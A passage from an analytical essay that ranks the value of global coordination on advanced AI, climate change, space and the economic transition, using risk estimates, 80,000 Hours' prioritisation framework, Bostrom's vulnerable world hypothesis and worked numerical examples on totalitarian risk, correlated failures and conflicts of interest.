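The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration.

By this measure, the satellite industry's problem, with a ratio of 5, looks worse than an AI race that ends in catastrophe three times out of four. The ratio doesn't measure how much is at stake. It also stays close to 1 when the only harm is a small chance of losing everything. If racing carried a 1% chance of extinction and had no other disadvantage, perfect coordination could raise the expected payoff by only about 1%, a ratio of 1.01.

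The price of anarchy also depends on the baseline used to measure payoffs. If both fishing states had 100 points of other income, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.02 with no change in the fishery. In the ten-country climate example, the total payoff without a treaty is zero, so the ratio is infinite. With the three-country treaty, the ratio is 150/45, or 3.3. The price of anarchy is useful for comparing rules within one industry, but it cannot rank the four areas.

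### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours asks where one more person or dollar would do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the answer into three factors:

- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Solvability, or tractability:** what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve.
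- **Neglectedness:** how few people and how little money the problem already has.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. To keep the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, then adds the scores.

For example, Ord estimates existential risk at 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change, which gives them 16 and 12 points for scale. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts yearly spending at about $1 billion for AI alignment and control and $1.6 trillion for climate, which gives 4 and 0 points for neglectedness. If doubling the effort would solve 1% of either problem, each gets 4 points for solvability. AI then has 24 points and climate change 16, so an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good when spent on AI.

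That advantage depends heavily on the estimates used. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the climate problem but only 0.1% of the AI problem, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 100. If we also replace Ord's 10% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, it shrinks to about four.

The ranking depends as much on how people define each problem as on the numbers. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. Most climate finance pays for things like solar farms and power lines rather than for getting countries to cooperate, so climate coordination could be neglected even though climate change as a whole is not.

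The framework also assumes that extra effort usually brings diminishing returns, but a treaty may achieve little until it has enough members. In the climate club example, the seventh member made joining worthwhile for all the rest, so a diplomat who recruited it would have achieved far more than one who recruited the fourth.

80,000 Hours currently ranks misaligned AI first, the use of AI to seize power second and pandemics third, though its guide describes the three as nearly tied. It includes gradual disempowerment and space governance among its emerging issues, where it thinks the right person might do even more good. Climate change is last on the main list, below war between great powers, factory farming and global health.

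80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category of problems in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, then added AI-enabled power grabs near the top in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). The group is "pretty sure" its order is wrong in some ways, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI.

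Part of its case against ranking climate change higher is economic. If the world economy keeps growing by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be about six times as rich as today. Losing 30% of that to climate change would still leave them 4.2 times as rich. This is a good reply to the fear that warming will make everyone poorer than they are now, but a weak one to the fear of collapse, because it assumes that growth continues.

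Dasdan ranks climate change second of the four, while 80,000 Hours ranks it last. Both rankings can be right, because a severe and difficult problem may already have so many people working on it that one more would make little difference. The two also define the other areas differently. For space, Dasdan grades debris, while 80,000 Hours considers who will govern humanity's expansion beyond Earth.

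### Ranking by avoidable risk and severity

To rank the four areas by the value of coordination, we can multiply each area's avoidable risk, the part that coordination could remove, by its severity. An existential catastrophe destroys most or all of humanity's future whatever its cause, so it is reasonable to start by treating severity as equal across the four areas.

| Area | Existential risk this century | Source of the range | Avoidable risk, in percentage points |
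|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 0.4–10% | Superforecasters; Ord | 0.08–8 |
| Economic transition | 0.04–1% | A tenth of the AI risk, after Davidson's guess | 0.008–0.8 |
| Climate change | 0.001–1% | Halstead, direct risk only; Ord, including indirect effects | 0.0002–0.8 |
| Space, including war | 0.001–0.17% | 1% of Ord's risk from nuclear war; 10% of his risk from great-power war | 0.0002–0.14 |

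The last column assumes that coordination could remove between a fifth and four-fifths of each risk. The figures for space and the economic transition are placeholders for testing the ranking, because nobody has published proper estimates for either.

The share of the risk that coordination could remove is uncertain even for AI. In Gan's model, the common rule on research removes 95% of the risk, while requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, removes only 29%. The 95% is probably too high, because the model assumes that extra time always brings more safety knowledge and that the danger ends when the race ends.

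The middle of each range (the geometric mean of its ends) is 0.8 points for AI, 0.08 for the economic transition, 0.013 for climate change and 0.005 for space. AI clearly ranks first, but the order of the other three could easily be wrong.

Climate change could rank above AI if we used the superforecasters' low estimate for AI and Ord's high estimate for climate change. The economic transition could not, even though its range also overlaps with AI's, because its estimate is always a tenth of AI's and the two rise and fall together. Even if coordination could remove only a fifth of the AI risk but four-fifths of the transition risk, the reduction in AI risk would still be 2.5 times as large.

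### Assumptions that reverse the order

The ranking depends partly on the time horizon. Over the next five years, AI might cause an existential catastrophe, but climate change and claims beyond Earth have little time to do so. Climate change ranks higher over a longer horizon because, if the climate is highly sensitive, much of the extra warming would come after 2100. If later centuries made its avoidable risk ten times as large, its middle value would be 0.13 points, above the economic transition's 0.08 for this century. The risk from AI could also grow over that time.

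**Weight on future people.** The superforecasters' median estimates imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100:

(0.38% × 8 billion) + (1.75% × 800 million) ≈ 44 million

The first term covers extinction, and the second covers catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. The specialists' estimates imply at least 312 million expected deaths from AI. 80,000 Hours expects climate change to cause "many millions of avoidable deaths" in the coming decades. If the total by 2100 were 100 million, climate change would rank above AI on the superforecasters' figures and below it on the specialists'. This comparison gives future people no weight and assumes that coordination could prevent the same share of deaths from each risk.

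On the superforecasters' figures, that person would not need to care much about the future to put AI first again. Suppose climate change also has a 0.1% chance of being existential. With F future people at stake, each given a weight of w, AI is the larger risk when

44 million + 0.38% × wF > 100 million + 0.1% × wF

which means when wF is more than 20 billion. At the current birth rate, that is about 150 years of births at full weight.

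Where space ranks depends on which risks it includes. Debris alone poses almost no avoidable existential risk. Adding war gives the range in the table, and adding long-run claims to resources beyond Earth could put space level with AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scramble for those resources permanently destroys 10% of the future's value, and coordination could prevent 80% of that. The expected loss avoided is 10% × 10% × 80%, or 0.8%, the same as the middle value for AI. Nobody has good evidence for either the 10% chance or the 10% loss. A loss of that size may not count as an existential catastrophe, but over a very long future it would still be enormous.

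In the table, the economic transition covers only the risk that everyone loses influence. Permanent rule by a few people who control AI could be counted under either AI or the economic transition, and 80,000 Hours considers it nearly as pressing as losing control of AI. Moving it from AI to the economic transition could make the two risks roughly equal in the ranking, even if nobody changed their view of what might happen.

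### Largest, hardest or most useful to work on

The four risks can be ranked by how large they are, how hard they are to coordinate on, or how much extra effort would help. A single list can hide the fact that these are separate questions.

| Area | Avoidable existential risk | Difficulty of coordination | Value of one more person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Largest on most assumptions | Few companies and traceable chips, but algorithms are easy to hide and the prize for winning may be huge | High, since only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control |
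| Climate change | Probably small, though it may kill many people | Emissions are fairly easy to measure, but many countries have to cut them | Lower on average, because so much money already goes to the problem |
| Space | Tiny for debris, unknown for long-run claims | Few states can launch, and rules on claims are easier to agree before anyone has much to lose | Possibly high for claims, if early rules last |
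| Economic transition | Very uncertain | One country can support its own unemployed, but keeping people in charge everywhere may need a worldwide agreement | Unclear, since 80,000 Hours knows of no convincing proposal to prevent gradual disempowerment |

The best answer to the last question also depends on who is asking. 80,000 Hours advises individuals, who can reasonably avoid a crowded field, but a government is one of the parties whose choices create the problem. In the ten-country example, the third country to sign raises the total benefit to the world from 0 to 45. So climate change's low rank on a list of careers is no reason for a large country to leave the Paris Agreement.

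## Checking for shared causes and for dangers in coordination itself

Some conditions make several of the risks worse at once, and an authority strong enough to force states to cooperate could itself be dangerous. The ranking accounted for neither, because it treated the four areas as separate and better coordination only as a benefit.

### Great-power rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China makes all four risks harder to manage. It makes an AI race less safe, gives both countries a reason to develop anti-satellite weapons, hinders climate agreements, and discourages each government from slowing or taxing its own AI companies. The Cold War accelerated the development of rockets and computers and led to larger weapons stockpiles, as poppinfresh notes in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022).

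Toby Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, far more than asteroids do. Yet people who worry about extinction, he told Wiblin and colleagues, tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to calm tensions between America and China.

Ord also warns that people can misuse the idea of a risk factor. Better education might lower existential risk slightly, but so might almost anything else people value, so someone could relabel the work they already wanted to do as existential risk reduction. A risk factor deserves special attention only if it is large and extra effort can change it.

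Rivals can still cooperate. The superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that severe and mild rivalry are equally likely this century, and that the two catastrophes in the table are independent at each level of rivalry.

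| | Severe rivalry | Mild rivalry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Catastrophic war that starts in space | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| At least one of the two | 28% | 5.9% | 17% |

Adding the 12% risk from AI and the 6% risk from space gives 18%, which is one point too high because it double-counts the cases where both catastrophes happen. Giving rivalry its own row would cause a much larger error. If states could keep rivalry mild, the overall risk would fall from 17% to 5.9%, so rivalry accounts for 11 points. Listing AI at 12, space at 6 and rivalry at 11 would give a total of 29%, but the AI and space rows already include those 11 points.

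Leaving rivalry out of the analysis is also a mistake. In this example, keeping rivalry mild would lower the total risk as much as eliminating the AI risk.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, among other works, criticises *The Precipice* for treating risks as nearly independent. Ord defends this on the grounds that two disasters with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, unless something links them. In the table, the shared cause raises the chance of both catastrophes from 0.7% to 1.0%, which is still far below the chance of either alone.

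Ord thinks a common stress could matter more by slightly increasing a large risk than through the risk it poses directly. If his 10% risk from AI were a tenth higher than it would be without climate change, climate change would account for 0.9 percentage points of it, about nine times the risk he attributes to climate change directly. An entry on *compound existential risk* suggests that warming could have this effect by increasing international tensions, which then trigger an AI race. Nobody has measured such an effect, and Ord calls his figures very rough guesses.

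### Links between the four areas

The strongest link is between AI and the economic transition, so slowing frontier AI would also give governments more time to prepare for job losses. Economic disruption could also add to the existential risk from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that many smaller disruptions from AI could weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust until a modest shock caused them to collapse. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not show that it is happening.

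AI's electricity use has had a modest effect on the climate so far. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their use would more than double by 2030. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, around 0.3% of world greenhouse gas emissions. The agency also thought that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy emissions by about 5% in 2035, more than data centres would add.

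Data centres in orbit, such as the ones SpaceX plans, could weaken an AI treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors, who could not easily visit a satellite. However, rockets are hard to hide, and companies make the chips on Earth, so a treaty could require inspection before launch and monitoring devices on board. This would be much easier to negotiate before many chips were in orbit.

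Disputes in one area can also halt talks in another. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled military ones because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The climate talks resumed that November. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, Vladimir Putin cited Western support for Ukraine. These cases are a reason to keep emergency channels, such as an AI hotline, separate from other negotiations. But linking issues can also help. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because it tied ozone policy to trade.

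### How the global system spreads damage

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that humanity faces one overall risk, to which many things contribute, rather than a list of separate risks. They use the death of a tenth of the population as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe, and divide the risk into four parts:

- **Hazards** are the events or processes that start the harm, such as a war or a drought.
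- **Vulnerability** is what makes a society suffer badly from a given hazard.
- **Amplification** is the process that makes the damage much larger than the direct impact.
- **Latent risk** is danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

Food shows how these parts interact. The world relies on a few staple grains, and a few countries and companies dominate production. This concentration raises output in normal years but makes the world vulnerable to a drought in several farming regions. Governments that respond by banning exports amplify the shortage. If the crisis grew into a collapse of industrial society, a latent risk would appear, because earlier generations have burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels that survivors would need to rebuild. However, survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities.

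Companies have good reasons to make the system more fragile. A company that keeps spare stock pays for it every year, while much of the benefit in a crisis goes to others. Companies therefore fail to coordinate on reducing vulnerability, even where nobody has created a new hazard.

The framework cannot show how much each of the four areas adds to the overall risk, because Arnscheidt and colleagues give no probabilities and say it is not a complete causal model. It is more useful for finding measures that help in many disasters at once, such as backups for critical infrastructure.

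### Could AI improve coordination?

AI can help governments detect what others are doing. UNEP uses it to search satellite images for large methane leaks, then alerts the governments and companies responsible. By October 2025 they were responding to about 12% of the alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. Better detection has not given most of them a strong enough reason to act.

Most of the evidence on forecasting comes from groups of people. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, cite a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It forecast rates of epidemic disease better than historical trends did. AI forecasters already rival the best humans on ordinary questions. They would help most if they could narrow the uncertainty about a dangerous threshold, since that uncertainty destroyed cooperation in Barrett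 and Dannenberg's experiments. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this for the climate or for AI itself.

The best evidence on finding agreement comes from a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. Their AI wrote statements meant to win the support of everyone in a discussion group. In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were discussing public policy and did not have to carry out any agreement.

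Meta's Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored more than twice the human average in 40 online games in 2022. The game required it to negotiate alliances, but its goal was to win. If every government had such a negotiator, each might get better terms without the agreements becoming any more stable.

AI advisers could also lead rivals to make the same mistakes. If both sides rely on models trained on similar data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

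### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for much stronger global coordination compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. In his more exact version, technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

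1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis covers more than existential catastrophe.

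Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000 people, enough to destroy every large city.

One defence would be to watch everybody. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

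The other defence, a global authority that can stop states from attacking first or overheating the planet, is the only one that addresses coordination failure between states. A government that watches its citizens closely can still join an arms race, and Bostrom accepts that better domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse. Mass surveillance would become relevant to AI if better algorithms let individuals build dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

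Bostrom doubts that the world can wait for clear evidence of a black ball. Building either defence would take years, while a dangerous recipe could spread online within days. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a danger, yet decades of talks produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and offers no overall judgement on surveillance or global government. Critics sometimes treat his paper as a plea for a surveillance state, to which a commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that its claims are conditional. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way the hypothesis describes and warns against relying too much on governance.

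### Lasting world totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks uniting the world against threats to humanity could be more dangerous than the threats themselves. He wrote for Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that later turned totalitarian. In *What the Future Holds*, he points out that past totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, China changed course after Mao, and Hitler lost a war after less than 13 years in power.

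A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could not escape such a government's policies by moving abroad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that AI could remove other limits on a dictator. Surveillance could prevent resistance, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and an AI system could carry out a dictator's orders forever.

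Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and raises it to 25% if only one country remains.

As a rough test, suppose existential risk stays at Ord's 1 in 6 per century. Humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is then (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. A world government that halved the risk would raise this chance to (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%. The gain of 26 points is about as large as the increase in totalitarian risk on Caplan's figures. But if existential risk is only 1% per century, it adds up to less than 10% over ten centuries, so even a government that removed all of it would not be worth the added risk of totalitarianism.

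The test treats lasting totalitarianism as equivalent to extinction. It also assumes that unification caused the whole increase in Caplan's odds. In some of the worlds with one remaining country, a totalitarian state conquered the others, so the risk of totalitarianism under a voluntary federation might be considerably lower than 25%.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of lasting tyranny over the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries and a 5% chance that they succeed. The ranking's middle estimate is that better coordination on AI would reduce existential risk by about 0.8 percentage points. An AI agreement would cancel that benefit if it raised the risk of lasting tyranny from 0.3% to 1.1%.

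### One error everywhere

A shared plan can also fail without a tyrant, because everyone may make the same mistake. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

Whether a common plan is safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five AI developers need a method for controlling their systems, and any method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw.

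| | Five different methods | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 41% | 10% |
| All five must fail | 0.001% | 10% |

A common method is safer if one uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity, because it gives the five developers fewer chances to get something wrong, but using different methods is far safer if the other four developers' systems could contain the uncontrolled one.

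Yang and Sandberg report that groups tend to perform worse when their members' judgements are highly correlated. They cite a proposal to reward people who are right when the majority is wrong. An AI agreement could do something similar by setting a common minimum standard while paying for rival approaches to alignment and for critics who try to break the approved one. Food supplies and shelters should be varied by default, because survivors need only some of them to last.

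### Limited agreements and independent inspectors

Most of the agreements in this comparison are far narrower than a world government. A treaty on chips would require monitoring data centres rather than people's homes. But a ban on AI research, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would require closer supervision of individuals. This is a disadvantage in addition to the difficulty of enforcing it.

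Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to approve the use of any powerful monitoring system. Suppose each of three inspectors has a 10% chance of approving an abusive search and a 10% chance of blocking a necessary one.

| Approvals needed | Abusive search goes ahead | Necessary search is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

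Requiring two of the three inspectors to agree is a reasonable compromise for searches. One inspector should be enough to raise an alarm, while sanctions or sabotage should need wider approval. The figures hold only if the inspectors are independent. If one government appoints all three and they always agree, the chance of abuse is 10% under every rule.

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A country can also start on its own. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may be good to begin with domestic rules. They think this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. Domestic rules would need no world authority, though they would slow China less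 if Chinese developers came to rely less on American work.

Narrow agreements leave other dangers in place, and the officials who run them may try to extend their own powers. Expiry dates and the right to leave would limit those powers, but they also make it easier for a state to return to racing. Arnscheidt and colleagues are right that any institution created to govern a complex system becomes part of it and may make things worse. This risk is a reason to test and revise institutions rather than to have none.

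### Who gains from the bad outcome?

The phrase "coordination failure" suggests that everyone wants the same thing. Yang and Sandberg find it too narrow because it draws attention to how groups fail and away from what they can do better than individuals. They prefer to ask how groups can process information well enough to reach common goals, but that question also assumes that the goals are common.

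Sometimes a few parties profit from creating a danger. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of the CO2 emitted so far, and that fossil fuel companies ran a disinformation campaign for decades. They also say these companies operate in a system that rewards them for selling fuel, so blaming only the companies or only the system would leave out part of the explanation.

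We can find a conflict of interest by comparing what each party, including people who have no say in the decision, gets now with what it would get under the proposed agreement. In an invented example, racing to build AI has a 10% chance of ruin, which would leave everyone with nothing.

| | If the race succeeds | Expected payoff from racing | Payoff from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 20 | 18 | 15 |
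| Rival company | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Public | 10 | 9 | 15 |

The leading company gains from taking the risk, even though nobody gains from ruin. Restraint would make that company worse off, so the race as it stands is not a coordination failure. The company would prefer restraint only if it thought the chance of ruin was above 25%.

Restraint raises the total payoff from 36 to 42, so compensation could leave everyone better off. If the public paid the company 4, the company would have 19 and the public 11, both more than they expect from the race. But paying companies to give up dangerous projects could encourage others to start them. The alternative is a law that the company cannot veto, which requires political power rather than better communication.

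The terms of restraint can create another conflict. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) go further and call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A leading company might favour restraint because it fears a catastrophe, because a freeze would protect its position, or for both reasons. Outsiders cannot see its payoffs, but they can ask whether it would accept the same limit if an independent regulator set it and rivals were free to catch up.
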